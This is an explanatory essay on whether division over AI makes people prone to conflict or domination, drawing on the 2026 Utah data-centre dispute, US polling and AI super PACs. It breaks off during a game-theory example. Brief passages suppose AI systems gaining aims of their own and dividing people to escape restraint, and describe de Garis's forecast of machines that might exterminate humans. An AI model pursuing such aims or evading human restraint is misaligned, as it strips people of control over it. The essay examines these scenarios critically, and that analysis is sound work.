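# Whether division into rival camps over AI makes people more vulnerable to conflict and domination

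## The question and the terms it needs

People disagree about whether anyone should build advanced AI, how fast, and for whose benefit. Some writers and politicians fear that this disagreement will divide people into hostile camps, which will fight each other or fall under the control of someone who gains from the split. This might be a rival state, an AI company, a domestic political faction or, in more speculative versions, AI systems themselves. Others think the division is harmless, or even useful, because a whole population is harder to control when its members don't all act together.

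In 2026 a dispute of this kind broke out in Box Elder County, Utah, where the investor and television personality Kevin O'Leary wants to build Stratos, a campus of data centres to house the computers that run AI systems. At full size it would use more electricity than the entire state, according to Kiplinger's *Mapping the Mega Data Centers Powering the AI Revolution*. Utah's Military Installation Development Authority, a partly governmental body that can bypass county zoning rules, proposed a site of 40,000 acres north of the Great Salt Lake. In early May the three county commissioners approved it while the crowd booed (KUER, *Box Elder's commissioners felt their hands were tied*, 2026). One of them, Lee Perry, soon said he had received death threats (Evans, *Box Elder County commissioner says he's received death threats*, 2026).

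O'Leary then went on Fox News and said that his staff had found "two cells inside of Utah" working against the project for the Chinese government. He named a nonprofit, Alliance for a Better Utah, and a consultancy, Elevate Strategies, which helps Democratic candidates. Both denied it. Reporters whose work appears in KERA News' *The theory taking the rich by storm* (2026) checked the nonprofit's tax documents and found revenue of around $200,000 in 2024, about what it had taken in each year for a decade. In June, under pressure from the president of the Utah Senate, O'Leary agreed to give up 20,000 acres, according to Harris (2026), in *Kevin O’Leary says he’ll shrink the Box Elder data center*. (KERA News has him shrinking the project to a quarter of its original size, but local reports in November still gave about 20,000 acres, which is half.)

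A camp is a group of people who share a position on AI and see themselves as opposed to another such group. The Utahns campaigning to stop Stratos are one camp, and the investors who call them dupes of Beijing are another. But a camp is rarely the same as a party, and many people belong to neither side. Perry and another commissioner lost their primaries in June to fellow Republicans, and Perry blamed the data centre vote. Yet Nathan Tueller, who beat him, did not think the commissioners had been wrong to approve the project. In November the only candidate who campaigned against data centres took about 38% of the early count for the other seat, according to Utah Public Radio's *After data center controversy, the Box Elder County Commission* (2026). The winner's website took no position on data centres.

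There is also more than one pair of camps over AI. In the congressional elections of 2026, a funding group called Public First spent more than $63 million on candidates who favour stricter regulation of AI, and its rival, Leading the Future, spent at least $54 million to promote light regulation. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* describes both as promoters of AI, backed largely by technology money. They disagree about regulation, but a resident of Box Elder County who wants no data centre at all might see little difference between them.

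### Three separate claims

Within a few months, there had been death threats in the county, the local government had believed it could not refuse, and people had made accusations about Beijing. These events belong to three different claims, any of which could be true while the others are false, though people who worry about division over AI tend to group them together.

The conflict claim is that camps divided over AI may fight each other. For that to happen:

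1. Enough people must join camps over AI, as opposed to holding assorted opinions about it or not caring much.
2. At least one camp must come to see defeat as intolerable, so that a lost vote or a court ruling does not end the matter for its members.
3. Some of those members must organise to use force, and have the means.
4. Whatever usually keeps political quarrels peaceful (elections, courts, police, a bargain both sides can trust) must fail.

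Conflict requires only two camps. A rival state might stoke the quarrel, a company might fund one side, and a government that joined in would make conflict more or less likely, but the claim does not depend on any of them. Conflict here also means more than isolated violence. A threat against a commissioner shows that somebody is hostile, but it is weak evidence that a camp is preparing to fight. The AI researcher Hugo de Garis has forecast a war over whether to build machines far more intelligent than people. The New Republic's *The AI Industry Is Discovering That the Public Hates It*, written after the April 2026 attacks on the homes of an AI executive and a city councillor, warns more modestly that the potential for violence will grow with the backlash unless companies change their conduct.

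The domination claim is that a divided population is easier for a third party to dominate. Domination is a state in which one actor can impose its will on a population that cannot effectively resist. A company would dominate a country if everyone's work and money ran through its AI systems and it could cut off anybody who objected. Box Elder County is nowhere near that: residents have sued, started work on a referendum and removed two commissioners. The claim needs the following:

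1. Some actor must stand to gain by imposing its will on these people, and must be strong enough to do it if they resist separately or not at all.
2. The same people must be strong enough to stop that actor if they resist together.
3. Their division over AI must be what keeps them from resisting together, and not ignorance, say, or the sheer cost of resisting.
4. The failure must last until the actor's position is hard to reverse.

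Division changes the outcome only if people could have defeated the third party by uniting. Perry defended his vote with an argument of this kind. He told KUER that the land was private and unzoned, so a developer could have bypassed the state authority and submitted building plans to a county official, who would have had 21 days to reject them and could have done so only on safety grounds. Voting no, he argued, would have left the county with the data centre but without the fire trucks, ambulance services and higher taxes he had negotiated. He said his vote secured "a seat at the table". If he was right about the law, the outcome did not depend on how united the residents were. The later cut of 20,000 acres is some evidence against him because it followed a public backlash that reached state leaders, but it does not show whether a united county could have stopped the project altogether.

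The divider is the third party that gains when others fail to act together. It could be a company that gains customers and freedom from regulation. It could be a domestic faction that uses its control of AI, or of the government that controls AI, to rule over opponents who will not cooperate with each other. A rival state could gain influence over a country's decisions without using military force. AI systems could also be the divider if they came to have aims of their own and people could not agree on whether to restrain them.

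Divide and conquer means gaining or keeping power over several parties by preventing them from acting together. An employer does this when he replaces trades with AI one at a time and assures each remaining trade that its jobs are safe. The definition requires the divider to act, so a company that merely benefits from a quarrel among its critics does not meet it, although the critics may end up just as badly off. Park and Tegmark (2023) argue in *Divide-and-Conquer Dynamics in AI-Driven Disempowerment* that AI companies and their backers exploit the disunity between people whose livelihoods AI is already taking and people whose livelihoods it will take later, and that both groups may end up disempowered, meaning that they lose their economic and political bargaining power.

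The foreign-attack claim is that a divided country is more exposed to attack from abroad. Here the third party can only be a rival state, or a group acting for one, and "attack" means armed force or serious sabotage, including sabotage by computer. The steps are these:

1. A rival must want something that it leaves alone for now because it expects effective resistance.
2. The quarrel over AI must weaken that resistance, for instance by holding up defence spending or making allies doubt the government, or must at least persuade the rival that it has.
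3. The rival must decide to use the opening instead of waiting for the quarrel to do more damage.
4. The attack must not reunite the country quickly enough to defeat it.

The Republican congressman John Moolenaar expressed the first half of this fear when he said that the Chinese Communist Party "works to divide Americans" over issues including data centres, according to The Statesman's *How China-linked operators used ChatGPT to stir America's tech debates*.

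There is some evidence that people in China have tried to influence the American debate over data centres. In June 2026, *“Data Center Bandwagon” Campaign*, a report by OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, described a group of accounts that the company had banned. The operators wrote their prompts in Simplified Chinese, posed as Americans, and produced comments and images that blamed data centres for rising electricity bills. OpenAI thought that they probably worked for a private Chinese firm with provincial governments as clients. OpenAI needs data centres, so it has a motive to make opposition to them look foreign. But its investigator, Ben Nimmo, told reporters that the debate already existed and that he saw no sign that the operators had succeeded in interfering with it. Darren Linvill, who tracks foreign influence campaigns at Clemson University, said in KERA News that his group had not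 found much either, though he could not rule out quiet payments. Other experts, quoted in Semafor's *China has a growing role in US tech discourse*, thought that Chinese media were probably exploiting existing divisions among Americans.

Even a successful campaign of this kind would fall well short of an attack. It would be evidence only about whether a rival can deepen the quarrel, which is one part of one step.

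President Trump has made an argument that differs from the foreign-attack claim, though it sounds similar. Before the November elections he warned that communities which refuse data centres would end up "backwards and poor", and said that China "could not be happier with this anti Data Center movement", as quoted in Hindustan Times' *Upset About Data Centers?*. He worries that America will build too little and that China will pull ahead. But a country whose citizens all opposed data centres would be united and would build even fewer. On this argument, the harm would come from the opponents of data centres winning, so evidence about the effects of division does not settle whether he is right.

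### Disagreement, polarisation and hostility

"Division" can mean several things, and the three claims do not all need the same one.

Disagreement is the mildest kind of division, in which people hold different views on some question. O'Leary's company applied for permission to switch water from irrigation to its Stratos data centre, and said the centre would use less of it than farming on the same land had. Ben Abbott, an ecologist who runs a Utah nonprofit, replied that the plan implied getting 10 to 100 times more power from each unit of water than the best power plants manage today, according to KSL's *Stratos Project water application reveals new details on massive data center*. Engineers could in principle resolve that with measurements, and the two sides can disagree without disliking each other.

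Polarisation is the clustering of people into a few large groups that are far apart in their views. A town where half the residents want to ban every data centre and the other half want no limits on them is polarised. A town whose residents are spread evenly from one extreme to the other has the same range of opinion but is less polarised, because they don't form two opposing blocs. A large majority on one side is a different pattern, and Americans look closer to this on the narrow question of a data centre in their own community. In a Gallup poll, 71% said they were somewhat or strongly opposed.

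Partisan sorting happens when views on an issue come to line up with party membership. Data centres are an example in Congress. Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) draws on a scorecard that rates every member's record on AI from 1 (sceptic) to 5 (booster). The two parties' averages are close on safety, jobs, regulation and national security, but on data centres Republicans average 3.64 and Democrats 1.97. This gap suggests sorting but does not by itself show polarisation, because averages don't show how widely each party's members are spread around them. Voters may also differ from lawmakers. Mother Jones' *Anti-populism is reshaping American politics* (2026) puts opposition to new data centres among Republicans nearly as high as among Democrats.

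Affective polarisation is dislike and distrust of the other camp's members, as distinct from disagreement with their views. For example, someone might assume that a neighbour who opposes a data centre must be paid from abroad, and stop arguing with her about its water use. Affective polarisation can grow while opinions stay the same. It can also be strong between people whose positions are fairly close, if each side misunderstands what the other wants.

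Organised hostility requires leaders, money and a plan to defeat the other camp, at the extreme by force, as well as dislike of it. Most organised politics stops far short of force. Public First and Leading the Future, for example, are organised and well funded, and they campaign with advertisements.

The conflict claim requires organised, violent hostility. Survey evidence that people disagree about AI, or even that they cluster at two extremes, doesn't establish most of its steps. The foreign-attack claim requires less, but the hostility has to spread beyond AI. Americans could loathe each other over data centres and still all support the defence of their country. A rival who counted on their quarrel would then be making a mistake, but the claim also covers rivals who misjudge, because such a mistake could do great harm to everybody.

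The claim that division makes people easier to dominate assumes the least about how they are divided. Polarisation or hostility might make joint resistance harder, but neither is necessary. Suppose an illustrator has lost most of her commissions to AI, and her friend, an accountant, expects his work to be safe for another ten years. They may like each other and vote the same way. If he sees no reason yet to spend time or money on her cause, she resists alone, and he may also have to resist alone when AI threatens his work.

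## How people take sides over AI, and how divided they are

An illustrator who has lost her commissions to AI and an accountant who expects to keep his clients want different things, but they belong to opposing camps only if each knows who shares their position and sees someone else as the opponent. AI's unequal effects could divide people into such camps. So could politicians who tell their supporters what to think about AI, campaign money, or a moral disagreement such as whether AI systems can suffer. Most of the good evidence on this comes from the United States.

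### Who gains and who pays

The gains and losses from AI fall on different people. A programmer may earn more by writing code faster, while a translator loses her clients. A data centre can bring tax revenue to a county while its neighbours live with the noise.

Borwein, Magistro, Alvarez and colleagues asked 6,056 Americans and Canadians what AI would do to prices, products and jobs, and whether it would help workers or replace them. They then used latent class analysis, a statistical method, to group respondents with similar patterns of answers. Dolan (2026) reports in *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence* that four groups emerged. One expected AI to assist workers and give consumers cheaper and better products. Another expected companies to replace workers with AI and consumers to suffer. People who saw AI as a threat preferred policies that delay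 job losses, such as restrictions on businesses, while optimists preferred policies that help workers adapt, such as retraining. These beliefs were associated with party preferences, and Borwein and her co-authors concluded that politicians could easily use them.

That conclusion is partly a forecast, and the data behind it are old. An account published by Caltech dates the survey to November 2023, a year after the release of ChatGPT, and the parties' attitudes to AI have changed since then. In 2023, 59% of Republicans and 46% of Democrats told pollsters that they were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, according to Mahoning Matters' *Divided Americans agree on one issue — AI — for the first time* (2025). When the Pew Research Center asked again in June 2025, the figures were 50% and 51%. Borwein and her co-authors asked about economic effects, not general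 concern, so both results may be right. But the party divisions they found in 2023 may not match those of today.

Worry about jobs differs by party. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026) describes a survey of 1,330 adult citizens in February and March 2026. Among those with jobs, 41% were somewhat or very worried that AI would cost them their job or some of their hours. The figure was 50% for Democrats and 32% for Republicans. The survey doesn't show why. Democrats may do different work or hear more warnings from people they trust.

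Differences in education work against a partisan split over AI. Toscano and Stone (2026), in *How U.S. Voters Feel About AI Accelerationism*, surveyed almost 6,200 Americans and found that 27% were fairly or very worried about losing their job to AI within two years, compared with about one in five of the college-educated. Voters without degrees now lean Republican, so a camp of the workers who feel most threatened would draw heavily on both parties.

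The people who lose out from data centres are those who live nearby. In August 2026, survey researchers asked 1,000 American adults about data centres in their communities and had them explain any opposition in their own words. Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) reports that 28% mentioned the environment, 15% their quality of life and 10% their utility bills. Another 13% distrusted AI or the industry in general. Most of these complaints are about a particular building's effects on its neighbours. They can produce a determined local camp, as they did in Box Elder County, but a higher electricity bill costs Republican and Democratic households the same.

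### Cues from leaders

Few people have time to study AI policy, so many may adopt the position of a politician they already trust, which political scientists call following a cue. President Trump has given his supporters a clear cue. After Republican leaders in Congress twice failed to pass preemption, a measure that would stop states from regulating AI, Trump signed an executive order directing two of his officials to propose national rules that would place only a minimal burden on AI companies.

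The change in Pew's figures is consistent with voters following their party leaders on AI. Between 2023 and 2025, the presidency passed from a Democrat to a Republican who promotes AI, while Republicans became less concerned about it and Democrats became more concerned. But ChatGPT and its competitors also spread widely in those two years, and two surveys aren't enough to separate the effects of these changes.

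Toscano and Stone ran an experiment that comes closer. They told each respondent about one candidate for Congress, whose party and position on AI they chose at random. The candidate might support making AI companies liable for harms to children, limiting state regulation of AI, or granting faster permits for power plants that serve data centres. Respondents then said whether this made them more or less likely to vote for that candidate. Because the assignment was random, differences between the answers come from the party and the position, not from differences between the respondents.

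If Republican voters had adopted their leaders' support for preemption, backing it should have helped a Republican candidate. Nationally, Republican voters were close to neutral on it, but they disliked it in the states where Toscano and Stone sampled most heavily, especially Michigan and Louisiana. Liability for harms to children helped candidates of both parties. These results call for caution because the Institute for Family Studies, which published the work, had already warned publicly against preemption, and because people are bad at predicting their own votes. The experiment also varied the candidate's position but not Trump's, so it shows only that Trump's support for preemption had not won these voters over by January 2026. Republicans might have answered differently if they had heard that Trump himself wanted preemption.

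Data centres are a harder test, because Trump has pressed for them so loudly. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports two waves of a survey. The second wave, in June and July 2026, had 1,320 respondents, of whom 1,241 had also answered the first. Between the waves, opposition to new data centres in the respondent's own area rose from 57% to 69% among Democrats and from 39% to 54% among Republicans. So Republicans moved away from their leader's position at least as much as Democrats did. Opposition rose by 12.5 points among the people who answered both times, so a change in the sample can't explain the shift.

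Trump's supporters have followed him more closely in their opinions of companies. In the Axios Harris Poll 100, which ranks the reputations of well-known firms, OpenAI scored one point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher in 2026, according to The Washington Times (2026). The ratings of Nvidia, Meta, TikTok and X also tilted towards Republicans. The newspaper adds that Democrats now have almost no favourable view of AI companies, but this is hard to reconcile with its report that 35% of Democrats, compared with 44% of Republicans, said their opinion of AI had become more positive in the past year.

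Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, does not fit the pattern, as its score differed by only one point between the parties. Yet Trump and his defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, had ordered federal agencies to stop using its products after the company refused to let anyone use them for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. If voters always took sides with their leaders, Republicans would have given Anthropic a low score. Perhaps many of them had not heard of the dispute. Anthropic first appeared in the ranking in 2026, so it has no earlier score for comparison.

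### Campaign money and the midterms

A super PAC is a group that may raise and spend unlimited sums on American elections as long as it does not coordinate with the candidates. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, explains that the two networks of AI super PACs, Leading the Future and Public First, each run an arm for Republicans and an arm for Democrats. They disagree over how strictly to regulate AI rather than along party lines. Leading the Future wants a single national rulebook that overrides state laws, and its donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each. Public First has significant backing from Anthropic.

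The most expensive fight between the Leading the Future and Public First networks was over a Democratic primary for a seat in Congress in June 2026. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, who had co-written New York's law on AI safety, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety.

Estimates of the total differ. Stan cites a tracker that counts $79 million in 68 congressional races. NDTV Profit's figures for the two networks, some of which come from the networks themselves, add up to at least $117 million. Some of the difference may be money for other offices, such as the $2 million or more that Leading the Future spent on the Florida governor's race.

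Forty-one of the 48 congressional candidates Leading the Future backed won in November, as did ten of Public First's 17, but Leading the Future had put much of its money into safe seats. Stan reports that most of the Republicans either network supported in the closest races lost. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, counts the AI and cryptocurrency industries together and finds that their side lost nine of the first twelve competitive races to be called.

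The worst defeat was in South Carolina, where two super PACs linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million to support the Republican senator Darline Graham. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won, in a state that Trump had carried by 18 points. The money may have hurt Graham by making her look like the industry's candidate. The Straits Times' *US midterms* suggests that heavy spending may have galvanised the opposition in some races. But the same article also lists reasons for the Republican defeat that are unrelated to AI. The president's party usually loses seats in midterms, and voters were angry about the cost of living and the war in Iran.

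It is hard to tell how many votes AI changed. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) describes exit polls in which over half of voters called data centres a major factor in their decision, and most of those who opposed having one nearby voted Democratic. In the August survey that Talking Points Memo describes, 48% of opponents planned to vote for the Democrat in their House race and 25% for the Republican. The link remained after the researchers controlled for party, ideology and demographics. But some voters might have chosen the Democrat first and then adopted the candidate's view of data centres, in which case the issue didn't change their vote. Most Republican voters also opposed a data centre in their area but still voted for Republican candidates.

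Politicians and donors are dividing over AI along party lines faster than voters are. Andreessen and Horowitz gave $116 million over the election cycle, mainly to Republicans, according to *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026). Ron Conway, the only Democratic donor Leading the Future had named, distanced himself from the group in October and said he would not give again. After the election, Greg Casar, who chairs the progressive Democrats in the House, said that protecting Americans from "AI billionaires" must be a top priority for the new Democratic majority. If Democratic leaders keep talking like this while Trump keeps promoting the industry, voters will get much clearer cues from their parties than they had in 2026.

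Both parties have exceptions. Byron Donalds, the Republican whom Leading the Future supported in Florida, endorsed state AI regulations that the network's funders oppose. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of the network's main beneficiaries, has called for federal guardrails. Campaign money can help elect a candidate without determining what he will do about AI. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

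### Whether AI systems can suffer

Jonathan Birch, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, warned in 2024 that he expected "social ruptures" between people who come to believe that some AI systems are sentient, meaning that they can feel pleasure or pain, and people who are sure that no machine can. Believers would accuse the others of cruelty, and the others would think the believers had been fooled by a clever imitation. Birch compared this to how societies differ over the treatment of animals, and he thought the quarrel could also divide families.

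A dispute like this would be harder to settle than one about data centres. A developer can pay for a fire station or promise to keep electricity bills down, and the neighbours may accept. It is less clear what offer would satisfy someone who believes that millions of minds are being tortured. There is also no agreed test that would show one side to be wrong. AI systems learn from human writing, so they can describe pain fluently whether or not they feel any.

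People already disagree about whether AI systems are sentient. In a 2023 survey by the Sentience Institute, an American research group, about one in five US adults thought that some already were, and 38% supported legal rights for sentient AI systems. But people can give a pollster an opinion without having to act on it. A woman who believes AI is sentient is unlikely to fall out with her brother over it unless she starts to expect something of him, such as that he stop using a chatbot or pay more for one certified as well treated. None of the midterm contests described above was decided by the question. For now, Birch's warning rests on a plausible argument and the analogy with animals, and there is no evidence yet of two groups who dislike each other over AI sentience.

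### Which questions divide the parties

In both waves of its survey, Annenberg asked whether the government has done too little to regulate AI. In the first, 77% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans answered "too little". In the second, 80% and 58% did. Majorities of both parties gave this answer, but the gap between the parties was more than 20 points in both waves. With a Republican president in office, a Republican's answer depends partly on what she thinks about AI and partly on whether she wants to criticise Trump.

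Russell, Smith and Cousens (2025), in *Views of AI and data centers*, asked whether there should be more regulation, without blaming anyone for the lack of it. They found that 63% of Democrats and 59% of Republicans said yes. They work for a progressive polling project and surveyed registered voters from an opt-in panel, so the two results aren't strictly comparable. But a gap of four points is much smaller than one of more than 20, and the wording is a likely reason.

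Loyalty has an even greater effect when the question names two leaders. In the first wave of its survey, Annenberg asked whether Kamala Harris, the Democrat who lost to Trump in 2024, would have done a better or worse job than he has on eight subjects. On regulating AI, 73% of Democrats and 8% of Republicans thought she would have done better. Annenberg emphasises that this 65-point gap was the smallest of the eight, compared with 75 or 76 points on the economy, inflation and immigration. But the figures in the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) show almost the same gap, 66 points, on the price of prescription drugs, and both are large partisan divides.

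The item is a poor measure of opinion about AI because respondents have to guess what Harris would have done, and many have no idea of her views on the subject. Most will answer according to whether they like her. The share who thought the two leaders would have done about the same is more informative. It was 24% for AI, higher than for any other subject, and 22% in each party. These people apparently don't yet connect AI policy with either leader.

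The table lists the main results, ordered by the size of the gap between the parties. They come from different samples and dates, so small differences between rows mean little.

| View | Survey | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | Pew, June 2025, in Mahoning Matters | 51% | 50% | 1 |
| There should be more regulation of AI | Russell and colleagues, December 2025 | 63% | 59% | 4 |
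| AI's impact on the US over ten years will be negative | Annenberg Public Policy Center, June–July 2026 | 41% | 36% | 5 |
| Oppose new data centres in their area | Annenberg Public Policy Center, June–July 2026 | 69% | 54% | 15 |
| Trust the US to regulate AI effectively | Pew, March 2025, in Mahoning Matters | 36% | 54% | 18 |
| Government has done too little to regulate AI | Annenberg Public Policy Center, June–July 2026 | 80% | 58% | 22 |
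| Harris would have regulated AI better than Trump | Annenberg Public Policy Center, February–March 2026 | 73% | 8% | 65 |

Democrats and Republicans disagree more about who should be in charge of AI than about AI itself. In *Trump and AI* (2026), a September poll of 1,007 likely voters, 80% of Democrats and 73% of Republicans chose safety over innovation as their priority for AI. But only 4% of Democrats approved of Trump's handling of AI policy, compared with 40% of Republicans. Another 42% of Republicans weren't sure.

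The larger gaps matter even if they reflect only party loyalty, because loyalty affects what people will accept. Voters in both parties may want stricter rules for AI companies, but if each party's voters reject any rules the other party writes, they will make no more progress than voters who disagree about the rules themselves.

Neither party has won the public's trust on AI. In an NBC News poll of 1,000 registered voters in March 2026, 20% thought Republicans would deal with it better and 19% thought Democrats would. A third thought both parties were bad at it, and 24% saw little difference between them (The Washington Times, 2026). Russell, Smith and Cousens had found 25% for Republicans and 23% for Democrats the previous December. *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) reports that Republicans had a small edge in a New York Times/Siena poll by September. This is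 surprising, because two months later Democrats won an election in which many of them attacked data centres. It suggests that voters were not yet treating "AI" and "data centres" as the same subject.

### Other countries, and the experts

Americans are unusually worried about AI. In 2025 Pew asked people in 25 countries whether they were more concerned or more excited about it. In the median country 34% were more concerned than excited, compared with 50% in the United States and 16% in South Korea. Americans' worries are therefore a poor guide to how people elsewhere will take sides.

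Democrats and Republicans also disagree about whether to trust the European Union with AI. In March 2025, 54% of Democrats had a positive view of its ability to regulate AI, and 52% of Republicans had a negative one. But 81% of Democrats and 73% of Republicans distrusted China on AI, so it would face widespread distrust if it tried to win over either party.

The public and AI experts disagree about AI much more than Democrats and Republicans do. In 2024 Pew surveyed more than 5,000 members of the public and 1,013 American experts, whom it found through AI conference programmes. It found that 56% of the experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of the public. Annenberg also got 17% in early 2026, when it asked about the next ten years. Experts may know more about what AI can do, but many also make their living from it, so it isn't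 obvious whose judgement we should prefer.

Politicians' views on AI also differ from the public's. *Causal Beliefs about the Economic Effects of AI* compares 1,100 local politicians in Canada with 5,510 of their constituents and finds systematic differences in how the two groups expect AI to affect firms, consumers and workers. These gaps matter more for domination than for conflict. A few thousand researchers and officials are not going to fight the rest of the population, but they have a great deal of influence over what gets built and on what terms, and many of them expect it to turn out well.

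### One side or two

None of these surveys measures affective polarisation over AI, which would require asking supporters and opponents of AI what they think of each other. Pollsters could adapt standard questions to do this. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026), a study of whether chatbots can correct misconceptions, measures hostility between Democrats and Republicans with three statements, including one that the respondent would want to stop spending time with a friend who turned out to support the other party. A pollster could ask instead about a friend who turned out to want a data centre in the area.

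The closest thing to such evidence is in the comments Toscano and Stone received. Some respondents complained that the survey was biased in favour of the industry, and one called AI "the ruination of the entire world". These people plainly hate AI, and probably the companies that make it. But the fear that people will turn on each other is about a different kind of hatred, such as hating a neighbour because she uses AI to write her emails.

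The spread of opinion is easier to measure. If Americans had formed two camps, most answers would lie near the two ends of the scale. In Annenberg's second wave, 18% expected AI's impact on the country to be positive, 39% expected it to be negative, 35% thought it would be equally good and bad, and 8% weren't sure. A question with no middle option can hide that middle group and make the country look split in two. *Most Americans Say AI Is Bad for Society* (Political Wire, 2026) describes an October poll in which 57% called AI bad for society and 42% called it good. Presumably many of those people would have chosen a middle option if they could. Opinion did become more negative during the year, at least among those who voted. In NBC's November exit poll, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good.

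Opinion on data centres is lopsided. In the second wave of Annenberg's survey, 44% of Americans strongly opposed a new one in their area and 5% strongly favoured it. Even among Republicans, 36% were strongly opposed and 6% strongly in favour. The opponents are the one large group here that might become a camp, since the other side consists of companies, investors and politicians with very few ordinary people behind them.

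Americans' differences over AI often cut across party lines. In the same survey, 54% of those who had not used AI in the past month expected its impact to be negative, compared with 29% of heavy users. The gap between the parties was only five points. The gap between users and non-users doesn't show that using AI changes minds, because people who dislike AI also avoid it. Opinions also differ by age. In the NBC poll, women and men under 35 disliked AI by margins of more than 40 points, while men over 50 were slightly favourable. A young Republican may therefore agree more about AI with a young Democrat than with his own father, which makes it harder for the parties to become rival camps over it.

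Many of these opinions also seem loosely held. Annenberg asked the same people twice, about four months apart, and their answers had a correlation of 0.55 on data centres and 0.64 on AI's impact on the country. A correlation of 1 would mean that everyone kept the same place relative to everyone else. Some of this movement is ordinary survey noise, but committed members of a camp would be unlikely to shift so much.

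Most Americans in both parties agree on AI regulation and data centres, and the public is not split into two camps over AI. People lean towards pessimism about AI's overall effect, though many are undecided. Voters divide by party mainly in their opinions of leaders and some companies. On AI policy, politicians and donors are more divided by party than voters are.

This could change, and survey questions that don't name a leader are the place to look for it. The gap between the parties on data centres did not grow between February and July 2026. But the share of Americans who were extremely or very concerned about AI's effects on the environment rose from 41% to 53% in a year, and Democrats accounted for much of the rise, according to *One issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms* (Ramakrishnan and Sanders, 2026). The environment was a partisan subject in America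 long before AI. If Democrats come to oppose data centres mainly to protect the climate, Republicans who oppose them because of the noise may find it harder to stay on the same side.

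## Why two camps might come to fight each other

Hugo de Garis forecasts a war on the assumption that people everywhere will eventually split into two hostile camps over AI, though Americans had not done so by November 2026. De Garis (1989) was already writing about an "artilect debate" in *What If AI Succeeds?*. An artilect, short for artificial intellect, is his name for a machine with vastly more mental capacity than any human.

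In *The Artilect War*, a 2008 conference paper, de Garis predicts that humanity will divide into three groups. Cosmists want to build artilects (artificial intellects), and for many of them this will be something like a religion in which people create the gods. Terrans want to stop them, because artilects might come to regard people as pests and exterminate them. Cyborgs want to become artilects by adding components to their own brains. Some Cyborgs hope this will end the quarrel, since everyone could become an artilect. But de Garis expects Terrans to see little difference between an artilect and an advanced Cyborg, and so to treat Cyborgs as Cosmists, which would leave two camps.

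In de Garis's scenario, the quarrel begins with household robots that get cleverer every year. People ask whether anyone should limit the machines' intelligence, and political parties form around the answers. As the machines approach human intelligence, alarm turns to panic. Attackers assassinate the heads of companies that build artificial brains, and burn or sabotage robot factories. The Terrans strike first, seizing control of a world government, which de Garis thinks will probably exist by the middle of this century, and start killing Cosmists and Cyborgs by the million. The Cosmists have expected this and armed themselves, so the purge becomes a war that kills billions.

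### Which steps he argues for

De Garis argues that the Terrans won't accept defeat because this war, unlike earlier ones that threatened countries, threatens the human species. They would rather kill a few million Cosmists than risk billions of lives. They also have to act before artilects exist, because artilects will easily defeat any human army. The Cosmists won't simply give up either, he argues, because by then artificial brains will be the world's largest industry, and neither the American nor the Chinese military will dare to fall behind in building robot soldiers.

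He asserts most of the rest without arguing for it. He does not explain why panic would lead to assassination, and it often doesn't. In the 1980s millions of people feared that nuclear weapons would end civilisation. They marched and voted, but hardly any of them tried to kill the weapons' designers. The April 2026 attack on an AI executive's home makes this part of the forecast easier to believe than it was in 2008, but a few attackers don't show that an army would form.

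A bigger gap in de Garis's argument is that the Terrans have no clear source of soldiers to seize a world government, since he argues that the defence ministries will side with the Cosmists. He also doesn't explain how a world with an arms race between China and America would come to have such a government within a few decades.

De Garis arrives at a death toll in the billions by extending the curve on a graph of past wars, which shows 1 million deaths for the Napoleonic Wars, 20 million for the First World War and 50 to 100 million for the Second. Three wars are too few to establish a trend. When he drew the curve, the world had also gone more than sixty years without another war on that scale, although weapons had become far more destructive.

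De Garis bases his prediction that people will divide evenly on a vote he holds at the end of his talks. He asks whether humanity should build artilects despite the risk that they might wipe it out, and audiences usually split between 50/50 and 60/40, in either direction. He thinks an even split will make the war more bitter. But people who attend a talk on artilects are unusual, and they can only answer yes or no. De Garis himself reports that most of them, like him, are highly ambivalent, so voting for one side doesn't mean they have joined a camp, let alone one they would kill for.

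Critics have mostly made fun of the forecast. The AI researcher Chris Malcolm called it "entertaining science fiction horror stories", according to Knowledge (XXG)'s *Hugo de Garis*, a copy of a Wikipedia article. A columnist in Christianity Today's *Human Nature on Trial* (2006) thought de Garis's book on the subject read like the premise of a summer blockbuster. Neither remark is an objection to a specific step in his argument. Some of his technical predictions have failed, including that computers would store one bit per atom by about 2020. But the argument for a first strike requires only that one camp is strong now and expects to be much weaker later, however the machines are built.

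### The first strike as a commitment problem

War destroys lives and property, so both sides would be better off if they could agree to the outcome they expect from a war without fighting it. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, argues that explaining why rational people fight therefore requires saying what stops them from making such a deal. High stakes aren't a sufficient explanation, because they give both sides more reason to make a deal, an option De Garis never considers.

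One of Fearon's answers is a commitment problem, in which a peaceful deal fails because one side cannot credibly promise to keep it once it is stronger. The other side may then launch a preventive attack, striking now because it expects to be weaker later.

Here is an example with invented numbers. Suppose that control over AI is worth 1 this year and 9 over all later years, and that the two camps could share it in any proportion. If they go to war, each side loses 1 from the fighting, and the winner keeps everything from then on. The Terrans have a 60% chance of winning a war today. Next year, when the Cosmists have better machines, that chance will fall to 20% and stay there.

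If the Terrans attack today, they can expect 5 (0.6 × 10 − 1) and the Cosmists can expect 3 (0.4 × 10 − 1). Together they would get only 8 of the 10 available, so both would prefer a deal that gave the Terrans 6 and the Cosmists 4.

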